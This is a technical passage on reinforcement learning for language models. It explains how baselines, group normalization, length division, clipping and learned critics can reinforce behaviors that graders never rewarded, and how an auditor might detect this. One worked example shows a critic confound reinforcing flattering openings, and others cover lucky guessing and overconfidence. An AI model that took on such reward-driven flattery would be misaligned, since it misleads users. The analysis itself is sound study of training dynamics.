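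Partway through a response, advantages do not average to zero. The expected advantage is positive after a promising start and negative after a mistake. In the earlier example of a model that sometimes slips, the success rate is 65% overall but 43% after a slip, so the expected advantage after a slip is −0.22. Checking raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. Suppose the old policy checks after 80% of its slips and the new model after only 70%. The signal is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.016, but the drift is 0.10 × (−0.22) = −0.022, so the update makes checking after a slip rarer even though checking helps. That widens the gap between the two policies, and another batch from the old policy would lower the rate even more strongly. After a clean start, the drift has the opposite sign and closes such gaps. Behaviors that occur mainly after mistakes are therefore the most exposed to this effect,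 and a ten-point gap is much more likely with old rollouts than with fresh ones.

Marek and Ryabinin found experimentally that the offset of the reward can decide whether training works. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and slightly altered the weights of the copy that generated the rollouts. If the two copies had been identical, rewards of 1 and 0 would have pushed the model in the same average direction as rewards centered on the group mean. With the altered copy, rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable and centered rewards the most stable. Rewards that are never negative make the model imitate the altered copy. That copy then receives the model's new weights plus the alteration, so the errors build up.

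*Regularized Score Centering* (2026) takes each token's log-probability gradient, called the score, and subtracts the average score from it. This is the training counterpart of subtracting p(x) from the behavior label. Exact centering removes the expected contribution of any baseline that doesn't depend on the action. The method also adds a penalty for moving away from the sampling policy. In the harshest test, on a 30-billion-parameter model with a very coarsely rounded sampler, centering reached 30% training accuracy, while the best alternative, capped importance weights, reached 12%. With milder rounding, even uncorrected training remained stable over 800 steps and reached 58%, so drift may be small in a carefully run system.

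Some developers shift the baseline on purpose. *Asymmetric REINFORCE*, a method from Meta, lowers it below the average reward so that training concentrates on successes. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this adds a term that trains the model to imitate the older policy's responses. In the notation above, lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 × (p_old − p_new) to the push on every behavior, which pulls good and bad behaviors alike toward their old rates. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that the shift, combined with a penalty for leaving the reference model, can protect against overestimating responses that the data barely cover.

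They also show that an off-policy update without importance weights for whole responses can leave an already optimal model unchanged, as a sound update should, only under two conditions. The update must include that penalty, and the baseline must equal the best achievable reward after subtracting the penalty.

The best baseline for learning may not be the average reward either. Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on stored answers to school mathematics problems, with rewards of +1 and −1, and varied the baseline. Accuracy peaked when the baseline gave correct answers about 10–20% of the total weight, whether correct answers made up 10% or 50% of the data. For the evenly split data, that corresponds to a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, while the average reward was zero.

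### Replaying a finished run

Sheng and colleagues observed off-policy instability when they replayed an archived training run. They took the rollouts from a 1,000-step run of Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, restarted from the same base model, and applied the original RL updates to the stored batches in their original order. The run used MaxRL, an algorithm that subtracts the prompt's success rate from each reward and then divides by that rate. The replay would have reproduced the run if the computation were exactly repeatable, but small numerical differences made the model diverge. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. Capping importance weights at 2 kept the replay stable until about step 600, when accuracy dropped sharply.

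Next they discarded the rewards and trained the base model to imitate every stored response, right or wrong, with one update per batch. This minimizes the same divergence that the baseline term increases, so it corrects small differences instead of amplifying them. The table gives the gap in success rate from the original run, averaged over checkpoints and over numbers of attempts from 1 to 32.

| Benchmark | Gap for the imitating model | Gap for the untrained base model |
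|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.2 points | 5.5 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 0.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.6 points | 49.0 points |
| AIME25 (contest mathematics) | 1.1 points | 2.5 points |

When the batches were replayed in reverse order, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the model reached the early rollouts. The model was evidently imitating whichever policy had generated its current batch.

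The baseline is probably not the only cause of the collapse. In a similar experiment with a smaller model, score centering reduced the divergence, but the replay still eventually fell behind the original run, even with importance weights. Replaying RL updates can work, though. For an image classifier with 1,024 sampled labels per image, the replayed updates came within 0.6 points of the original run.

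These results rule out auditing a suspect reward by subtracting it from the stored rewards and replaying the updates, which would avoid generating new rollouts. If the replay collapses even with the original rewards, a difference between replays with and without the suspect reward could come from the instability rather than the missing reward. Imitation is stable, but it can't show what the reward did because it doesn't use rewards. It would presumably copy any verbal tic in the rollouts along with the mathematics, although the team measured only accuracy.

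## How group averages, normalization and clipping change what is reinforced

Subtracting a prompt-level baseline doesn't change the average update when responses are sampled from the current policy, but most trainers do more than subtract a baseline. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, often divides again by the response's length, and clips the update. Some of these steps change only how strongly training reinforces or discourages a behavior, while others can reverse the direction.

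### A group mean that includes the response itself

GRPO's baseline includes the reward of the response under evaluation. Let V be the policy's true average reward on the prompt and G the group size. A response with reward r adds r/G to its own baseline, and the other responses add (1 − 1/G)V on average. Before any division, its expected advantage is therefore

r − r/G − (1 − 1/G)V = (1 − 1/G)(r − V).

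The factor is 0.875 for groups of eight and 0.94 for groups of 16. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that multiplying the advantages by G/(G − 1) gives exactly those of RLOO, a method that compares each response with the average of the others. The shrinkage is the same for every response, so it favors no behavior, and a slightly higher learning rate offsets it. In the earlier 30% example, the covariance score from groups of eight would average 0.055 instead of 0.063. An auditor needs to correct for the factor only when comparing groups of different sizes.

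In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to the group mean: it can give a failed response a positive advantage. Suppose a judge scores four failed attempts at −2, −2, −2 and −1. Their mean is −1.75, so the last attempt gets +0.75. CoRPO raises the baseline to a minimum passing score whenever the group mean is lower, which makes all four advantages negative.

By the neutrality proof, however, replacing one constant baseline with another doesn't change the average push. Behaviors typical of the −1 attempt still become more likely relative to those typical of the −2 attempts, because the judge scored that attempt higher. An auditor would find this push in the reward part of the score. In tests with Qwen3-8B, Garg and colleagues found that CoRPO models did better than GRPO models on mathematics after training on coding, and on coding after training on mathematics.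 If the average push is nearly the same, these gains probably come from less noisy updates or from the repeated steps on each batch.

### Groups in which every response earns the same reward

A group has no effect on GRPO's update when all its responses get the same reward. With a success rate of p and G responses per group, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is 43% of the time at a success rate of 10% or 90%, but less than 1% of the time at 50%.

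Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that in the remaining groups, which contain both correct and wrong responses, the average advantage is too low on prompts the model solves less than half the time and too high on prompts it solves more than half the time. For example, a mixed group of eight has at least one correct response, so its mean reward is at least 0.125 even if the true success rate is 1%. The table shows the effect for a success rate of 10% and groups of eight, without division by the standard deviation.

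| Response | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.90 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| Wrong | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

The last column is 0.875 times the first, so the only distortion that remains across all groups is the harmless shrinkage caused by the group mean. Yang and colleagues also state that their result applies only to mixed groups and that the error averages to zero across all groups.

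The bias therefore changes only the size of a prompt's expected update, not its direction. Uniform groups contribute nothing whether or not the trainer keeps them, so the average update from mixed groups is the average from all groups divided by the probability of a mixed group, which is positive.

How the trainer replaces the groups it drops can change the relative weight of prompts. If it draws a new prompt at random, the weight of every prompt rises by the same factor on average. If it samples the same prompt again until it gets a mixed group, a prompt with a 10% success rate has 1.76 times its usual weight, while one with a 50% success rate has 1.01 times. A behavior that helps mainly on hard prompts would then spread faster.

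Yang and colleagues propose a correction that strengthens updates on hard prompts and weakens them on easy ones. It improved GRPO's results on five mathematics benchmarks, which is evidence that the new weights are useful but doesn't show that GRPO's updates were in the wrong direction on any prompt.

Some methods for learning from all-wrong groups can reinforce a behavior whether or not it helps. *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) takes prompts on which the first few responses all fail, samples about 20 more at a higher temperature, and trains only on the correct ones. Without the wrong responses, the advantages no longer average zero, so the drift term for off-policy data can be nonzero. If one response in 20 is correct, its normalized advantage is 4.36, which averages 0.22 over all 20 with the discarded ones counted as zero. A behavior that appears in 30% of the high-temperature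 responses but 20% of ordinary ones then gets an extra push of 0.10 × 0.22 = 0.022, even if it doesn't help, unless the trainer corrects for the temperature.

An auditor who averages the push over only the groups that were kept will overstate it on the 10% prompt by the same factor of 1.76. To correct this, the auditor needs the number of dropped groups.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

If k of the G responses in a group are correct and rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct response an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)). The table applies these formulas to groups of 16.

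| Correct responses | Each correct response, undivided | Each correct response, divided | Each wrong response, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

A lone correct response has almost twice the advantage of a correct response in a balanced group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation raises that ratio to almost four.

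Let q₁ be the share of correct responses that show a behavior, and q₀ the share of wrong ones that do. In a group with rewards of 0 and 1 and standard deviation σ, the expected push on the behavior is σ²(q₁ − q₀) without dividing by σ and σ(q₁ − q₀) with it. Both have the sign of q₁ − q₀, so dividing by σ can't reverse the push on a single prompt. It does give more relative weight to very easy and very hard prompts, where σ is small.

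Dividing by the group's standard deviation can reverse the overall push on a behavior across a set of prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 50%, and the behavior appears in 40% of the correct responses to them and 30% of the wrong ones. The other half have a success rate of 5%, and the behavior appears in 10% of the correct responses and 50% of the wrong ones. In groups of 16, the average push without the division is +0.023 on the first half and −0.018 on the second, so the behavior is reinforced overall. With the division, the averages are +0.048 and −0.062, so it is discouraged overall.

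Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. Their GRPO variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) measures the bias in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, whose difficulties follow those of a real mathematics dataset. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% contributed 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. The difference is modest, partly because in many groups at those extremes every response gets the same reward, so the group contributes nothing under either rule.

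An auditor can detect the effect by computing the score twice, once from the logged advantages and once from the rewards minus the group mean, and comparing how much each difficulty range contributes to each score.

### Lucky guesses

On a prompt that the model rarely gets right, a correct answer is more likely to be a guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question with four options, where guessing alone should produce four correct answers in a group of 16. If only one response is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87 whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed.

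Even so, training reinforces guessing on a given prompt only if guessing succeeds more often than reasoning, and so is more common among correct responses than wrong ones. This can happen when the model's reasoning usually leads to a plausible wrong option. Such prompts have low success rates, so normalization strengthens their updates.

Guessing can also succeed on questions without listed options. Of 7,399 mathematics training problems, 56% had answers in a limited set, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10. But based on the paper's estimates, a random guess would be right only about 1.5% of the time over the whole dataset. A model that favors common answers would do better, but guessing should still be much less of a problem than on multiple-choice questions.

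Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every correct response the same advantage and scales the penalties on wrong ones so that the advantages in each group still sum to zero. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with several methods, including SignBalance and GRPO. On four benchmarks with few possible answers, SignBalance averaged 43.1% and GRPO 38.5%. On four with open answers, SignBalance averaged 30.1% and GRPO 30.0%.

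These results don't establish that the division caused the problem. Dr. GRPO, which omits it, scored 38.6% on the benchmarks with few possible answers, about the same as GRPO. DAPO, another variant, keeps the division but scored 42.8%. The benchmarks also measured only accuracy, not how often the models guessed. An auditor could label responses that give an answer without supporting work and compare how strongly training reinforces or discourages them with and without the division.

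### Overconfidence

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can reverse the direction of the update even on a single prompt when chance affects the reward of the whole group. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event, such as the result of a laboratory experiment. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

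Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the responses in a group give its probability as 70% while the other half give it as 90%. The table shows the advantage of the 90% responses.

| Outcome | Chance | Advantage, undivided | Advantage, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | +0.13 | +1 |
| It doesn't happen | 30% | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.08 | +0.40 |

The reward discourages overconfidence because the loss when the event doesn't happen is over four times the gain when it does. But the rewards are also more spread out when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by their larger standard deviation makes the loss and the gain equal. Training then favors the 90% answer whenever the event is more likely than not.

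Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO with and without dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. They used 10,000 simulated questions and a minimal model that chose a probability between 1% and 99%. With the division, the model learned to answer every question with 1% or 99%, and its average calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239. Without the division, the error was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, which don't use this division, also produced well-calibrated models. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions was almost the same for all methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

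The same thing could happen whenever one random event affects a whole group's rewards, for instance when a single human rater with unusual tastes scores every response to a prompt.

To find such a push, an auditor can label responses that state a probability above some level and compute the covariance score from the advantages with and without the division. In the example, the score for saying 90% is −0.04 from the undivided rewards and +0.20 from the logged advantages. The opposite signs show that the division caused the push. Here the auditor should not rescale the reward before splitting the score, because that would attribute the push to the reward rather than to the division.

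### Dividing the loss by response length

The original GRPO objective averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. This multiplies each token's update by A/L, where A is the response's advantage and L is its length in tokens. If two correct answers of 500 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of +1, each token of the shorter one gets twice the weight. If the same two answers were wrong and had an advantage of −1, each token of the shorter one would get twice the penalty. Liu and colleagues conclude that dividing by length favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

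If length is unrelated to correctness, these two effects cancel over all the responses to a prompt. They no longer cancel when the start of a response already determines whether it will succeed. After a mistake that guarantees failure, every continuation has a negative advantage, but longer ones are penalized less per token and so become more likely. After a start that guarantees success, shorter continuations become more likely. The average length of all responses would then rise only if wrong answers grew by more than correct ones shrank, which seems plausible because a wrong answer can continue up to the token limit.

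To test the effect, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which replaces the response length in the divisor with a constant. Responses grew with the reward under both methods, but after the reward leveled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. Because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes, although in theory the division by length is the likelier cause of the extra growth.

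PPO's published objective does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including those in TRL and verl. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

It is uncertain how much of the growth in reasoning length comes from this effect. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth mainly to the even spread of credit over tokens combined with the division by length. But responses also grew under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. Liu and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model trained with GRPO, also fit the explanation poorly. Its correct answers to 500 mathematics questions were 8.0 times as long as those of the model before RL, and its wrong answers were 7.9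 times as long. If the division were the main cause, wrong answers should have grown much more than correct ones. The comparison is rough because the two models failed on different questions.

The length effect doesn't seem to explain differences in accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training only on correct responses, which should favor short answers under GRPO, with training only on wrong ones, which should favor long answers. Repeating the experiments without the length bias produced the same pattern of accuracy.

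*What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve. That symptom can have other causes, so an auditor should check the training configuration to see whether the trainer divides by response length. The logged advantages don't show this, because the division happens later, in the loss. The auditor can reproduce its effect by multiplying each advantage by the average response length divided by that response's length. For example, suppose all continuations after a mistake have an advantage of −1, and half have 500 tokens while half have 1,000. This adjustment changes the score for the longer continuation from zero to +0.19.

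The adjustment also matters for other behaviors, because each token in a short response gets more weight. Successes would reinforce a habit of answering without showing work, and failures would discourage it, more strongly than the plain covariance score suggests.

### Rewards with several parts

Many runs add a small bonus for style or brevity to the reward for a correct answer. When every response in a group is correct, their rewards differ only in the bonus, so the bonus alone determines the advantages.

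Dividing by the standard deviation then gives this small difference as much weight as correctness. Suppose all eight responses are correct and the four shortest get a bonus of 0.01. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the short responses get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, the same as correct and wrong responses get in a group where half are correct. If half of the correct and half of the wrong responses in such a group are short, the bonus changes the advantages by only ±0.01, a hundredth of its effect when every response is correct. Without the division, the bonus would contribute ±0.005 in both groups.

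The bonus also becomes more influential as the model improves. In groups of eight, all the answers are correct 0.4% of the time when the success rate is 50%, 43% of the time when it is 90%, and 92% of the time when it is 99%. Late in a successful run, a bonus that developers meant as a tie-breaker can supply most of the training signal. The same problem occurs in all-wrong groups if wrong answers can earn the bonus, so a model may learn to format wrong answers neatly.

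A length penalty that applies only to correct answers behaves differently. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyze a reward of 1 − γL for a correct answer of L tokens and 0 for a wrong one. If n of G responses are correct, with an average length of L̄, a correct response has the advantage

(1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G)L̄).

They argue that the penalty should compare L with L̄, the average length of correct answers. Subtracting the group mean instead compares L with (n/G)L̄, which is smaller. Suppose γ is 0.0001 and two of eight responses are correct, with 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Their advantages are 0.70 and 0.50. Comparing L with L̄ would make them 0.85 and 0.65.

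This loss comes from the penalty rather than the group mean. The two correct answers earn 0.9 and 0.7 and the wrong ones earn 0, so a correct answer earns 0.8 more on average, whichever baseline the trainer subtracts. The penalty reduces the reward for being correct, especially on prompts that need long answers. An auditor who splits the score will find this effect in the reward part.

Peng and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on contest mathematics, with and without a length penalty. The table compares RLOO without a penalty to GRPO with one.

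| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, RLOO | Accuracy, GRPO with penalty | Average tokens, RLOO | Average tokens, GRPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, GSM8K | 85.1% | 76.1% | 1,921 | 421 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 23.3% | 11,202 | 10,160 |
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 87.2% | 77.2% | 1,424 | 224 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 | 30.8% | 27.5% | 7,994 | 6,437 |

The paper emphasizes the harm on hard problems, but accuracy fell by more points on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. This would be expected if length alone determined the advantage on prompts the model always solved, and the division then scaled that advantage up to full size. The evidence is indirect because the two methods differ in more than the penalty and neither model trained on GSM8K.

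Peng and colleagues' own method compares lengths only among correct answers and doesn't divide the combined advantage by its standard deviation. It pushes hardest for short answers on easy prompts, yet the DeepSeek model kept 85.0% accuracy on GSM8K with 1,211 tokens. Pressure to be brief on easy prompts is therefore not harmful as long as it isn't too strong.

An auditor who has each part of the reward can compute the score separately for groups in which correctness varies and groups in which it doesn't. If the score comes mostly from groups in which correctness doesn't vary, a minor part of the reward is probably responsible. If the log has only the total reward, the auditor has to grade correctness again to tell the two kinds of group apart.

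### Clipping and random rewards

Clipping has no effect on the first step a trainer takes on a batch, because every token's probability ratio is then 1. On later steps, the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on this ratio affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%. A token with a probability of 90% cannot reach the upper limit, because 1.2 × 90% is more than 100%, but it can reach the lower limit, at 72%. Clipping therefore restricts decreases in the common token's probability but not increases. If positive and negative advantages are equally frequent, the common token should tend to become more common.

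In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment where this effect could appear. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, so no behavior had a higher expected reward than another. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

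Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. With random rewards, this share eventually reached 95.6%. Answers with code were originally correct 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, so writing code more often could raise accuracy even if the model learned no mathematics. To test this, the team made the untrained model begin its answers with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, and its accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, which is worse at reasoning with code, from 41.6% to 22.2%.

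The first version of the paper offered clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation. Their main evidence is a comparison over about 650 steps. With clipping, accuracy and the use of code both rose. The team removed clipping in three ways, by turning it off in the code and by changing either of two batch sizes so that the trainer took only one step per batch. None of those runs showed the same rise. However, runs without clipping varied greatly between random seeds, and some improved by chance, which weakens the comparison.

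*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. It derives an upper limit on how much clipping can change the training objective and concludes that, under random rewards, the effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. It argues that clipping lowers entropy, which makes the model more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. The paper also reports gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues found that such rewards rarely helped models outside the Qwen family.

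Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The improvement from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which contains newer problems. According to the review, the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

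Contamination could explain why accuracy rose on one benchmark, but not why random rewards would make a model write Python more often. The change in behavior matters more for an audit, and clipping is still a plausible cause. Chance is another, since random rewards moved Olmo 3 far in the wrong direction in Clay and colleagues' experiment. Clipping doesn't distort every behavior, though. Bereket and Leskovec found no effect on calibration, even when they reduced the clipping threshold from 0.2 to 0.001.

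The covariance score doesn't include the effect of clipping, because the trainer clips tokens after computing the advantages. This can help an auditor narrow down why a behavior spread. With random rewards, 1,000 rollouts per step and a behavior rate of 65%, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.015 in one step and 0.0009 when averaged over 300 steps. If the average score is that close to zero while the behavior keeps spreading, neither the reward nor chance can explain the rise at first order. Clipping would then be one possible cause, along with the second-order effects of large steps and spillover from related behaviors.

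Most logs lack the data needed to confirm that clipping was responsible. TRL records the share of tokens that hit each limit, but not which tokens. With a saved checkpoint, the auditor could repeat a short stretch of training with one step per batch and again with the original settings. The auditor would need to run each version several times with different random seeds, because a single pair of runs could differ by chance.

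## How learned critics reinforce what the grader did not reward

PPO uses a critic to give each token its own advantage. The setting λ determines whether the critic acts as a neutral baseline or as a second source of reward. In the second case, training can reinforce any behavior that raises the critic's predictions, even if that behavior doesn't affect the grader's score.

### From prediction errors to advantages

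Let sₜ be the prompt plus the response up to token t, and V(sₜ) the critic's prediction of the final reward from that point. The *one-step prediction error* is

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where the reward rₜ is zero until the last token and V is zero once the response has ended. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots, adds up these errors with decreasing weights:

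Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + ...

λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, each later prediction is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel, leaving Âₜ = R − V(sₜ), where R is the final reward. V(sₜ) depends only on the text before the token, so it is a baseline, and errors in it can't change the average update.

Below 1, the later predictions no longer cancel. If the reward arrives n tokens after the current one, the same sum becomes

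Âₜ = (1 − λ) · [V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + ... + λⁿ⁻¹V(sₜ₊ₙ)] + λⁿR − V(sₜ).

The critic's later predictions now partly replace the reward, which is called *bootstrapping*. With λ = 0.95 and n = 100, the actual reward gets 0.6% of the weight and the predictions get the rest. The first prediction, V(sₜ₊₁), is computed from a state that includes the token the model just chose, so it depends on the action and the neutrality proof doesn't apply. At λ = 0 only δₜ remains, which is the biased actor-critic case from the earlier correspondence.

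Schulman and colleagues also describe GAE as *reward shaping*. Each δ acts like a small reward for improving the critic's prediction, and λ gives later δs less weight. At λ = 0.95, those more than about 20 tokens ahead have little weight. Any bias this adds comes from the critic's mistakes, because with an exact critic the later δs would average zero whatever token the model chose.

### Stopping or continuing

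Suppose the model can either end a response or continue it, and the expected reward is 0.6 either way. The critic predicts 0.3 for every unfinished response. If the model stops, the expected advantage is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If it continues for another 100 tokens, the prediction stays at 0.3, so every δ is zero until the last, which averages 0.3. With λ = 0.95, that error adds only 0.95¹⁰⁰ × 0.3 = 0.002 to the advantage of continuing. Stopping therefore gets an advantage about 0.298 higher, even though the expected reward is the same. At λ = 1, both choices get an expected advantage of 0.3.

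In general the gap is (0.6 − 0.3) · (1 − λⁿ), so it depends on λ and on how far away the reward is.

| λ | Reward 100 tokens away | 1,000 tokens away | 10,000 tokens away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.298 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.99 | 0.190 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.999 | 0.029 | 0.190 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model stops at this point 10% of the time, the covariance score for stopping is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.298 = 0.027, all of which comes from the critic. A critic that overestimated the value of unfinished responses, at 0.9 for example, would reinforce continuing by the same amount.

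### Flattery as a sign of an easy prompt

The same mechanism can bring back the confounding by prompt difficulty. In an earlier example, a model flattered in 80% of its responses to easy prompts and 20% of its responses to hard ones. It succeeded on 90% of easy prompts and 10% of hard ones, whether or not it flattered. Suppose the critic can't distinguish easy prompts from hard ones by the prompt alone. Its best prediction of the probability of success is 0.50 before the response starts, 0.74 after a flattering opening, and 0.26 after a plain one, because flattery is evidence of an easy prompt.

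Those predictions are accurate on average, but they add 0.24 to the advantage of the flattering opening and subtract 0.24 from that of the plain one. If the critic's predictions reflect the prompt's difficulty 50 tokens later, the correction reaches the opening with a weight of only 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.08. Flattery then has an advantage 0.48 × 0.92 = 0.44 higher than the plain opening on both kinds of prompt, and a covariance score of 0.16 × 0.44 = 0.07. At λ = 1 the correction has full weight and the score is zero. A real critic would probably predict difficulty better than this, but any remaining uncertainty could favor habits that are more common on easy prompts.

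### The collapse in response length

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance saw a large critic-driven change when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on contest mathematics. They used PPO with λ = 0.95, a default from work on games and simulated robots, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. A program scored only the final answer, giving +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. Soon after training started, responses became much shorter and accuracy on AIME problems fell.

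The critic had started as a copy of a reward model, which was also common practice. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give lower scores to less complete text. The critic's predictions therefore rose as a response went on, which inflated the advantages, especially for early tokens.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model came to favor early tokens and so wrote less. This explanation leaves out a step, because adding the same amount to every token the model could have chosen at a given position is a baseline and has no average effect. The stop-or-continue example suggests that the missing step is a difference between ending the response and continuing it. If the critic scored unfinished text low enough, the score would jump from a low prediction to the actual reward when the response ended, but rise only slightly when it continued.

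The reward was not favoring the shorter responses. The checking program did not score length, and although length can still affect the reward by changing whether an answer is correct, accuracy fell along with length. The collapse also disappeared when the team trained the critic properly before starting RL, with the same checking program.

The first repair, *value pretraining*, keeps the policy fixed, samples responses from it and fits the critic to their final rewards. The second, *decoupled GAE*, uses λ = 1 to compute the critic's training targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. If λ were below 1 for the critic too, its targets would include its own predictions, and little of the final reward would reach early tokens. The team calls PPO with both repairs value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO.

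| Method | Context limit | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8,000 tokens | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 8,000 tokens | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 8,000 tokens | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 8,000 tokens | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 8,000 tokens | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 8,000 tokens | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 16,000 tokens | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO | 16,000 tokens | 48.8% |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but that compares PPO at the shorter limit with VC-PPO at the longer one. With both at the shorter limit, the rise is from 5.6 to 41.9. Accuracy also depended on how long the critic was pretrained. After 100 steps of RL, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The critic may have begun to overfit by 150 steps, which would explain the drop.

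The ablation labeled as lacking decoupled GAE also scored 29.4%. It matches the λ = 1 run on three of four measures, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, it doesn't show what happens when both use λ = 0.95.

The unbiased setting, λ = 1, did worse than every lower value in the table. Developers therefore have a reason to accept some bias in exchange for less noise, and an auditor can't assume that a successful run used a neutral critic.

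### Can an arbitrary critic be harmless?

Yuan and colleagues justify the decoupling by stating that the critic adds no bias to the policy gradient, whatever values it predicts. The stop-or-continue example contradicts this for any λ below 1, because a critic that always predicts 0.3 reinforces stopping.

They rewrite the advantage as a weighted average of estimated returns minus V(sₜ), then correctly remove V(sₜ) because it is a baseline. But each estimated return except the last ends with the critic's prediction for a later state, and those predictions depend on the chosen token. Their conclusion therefore holds only at λ = 1, where those predictions have zero weight. Schulman and colleagues had already noted that a lower λ adds bias when the critic is inaccurate.

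Decoupling can still reduce bias in practice. Fitting the critic to actual rewards should make it more accurate, and a more accurate critic adds less bias at any given λ.

### Settings close to 1

A fixed λ affects long responses differently from short ones, because the reward's weight shrinks with every token. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from ByteDance, sets λ = 1 − 1/(αL) for a response of L tokens, with α = 0.05. For a response of 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998, which extends the range of credit from about 20 tokens to 500.

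Together with six other changes to PPO, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's AIME 2024 score from 5 to 60. The score fell to 11 without value pretraining, 33 without decoupled GAE, and 45 without the length-dependent λ. The value pretraining ablation, which the VC-PPO paper lacks, is strong evidence that a badly initialized critic can ruin a run.

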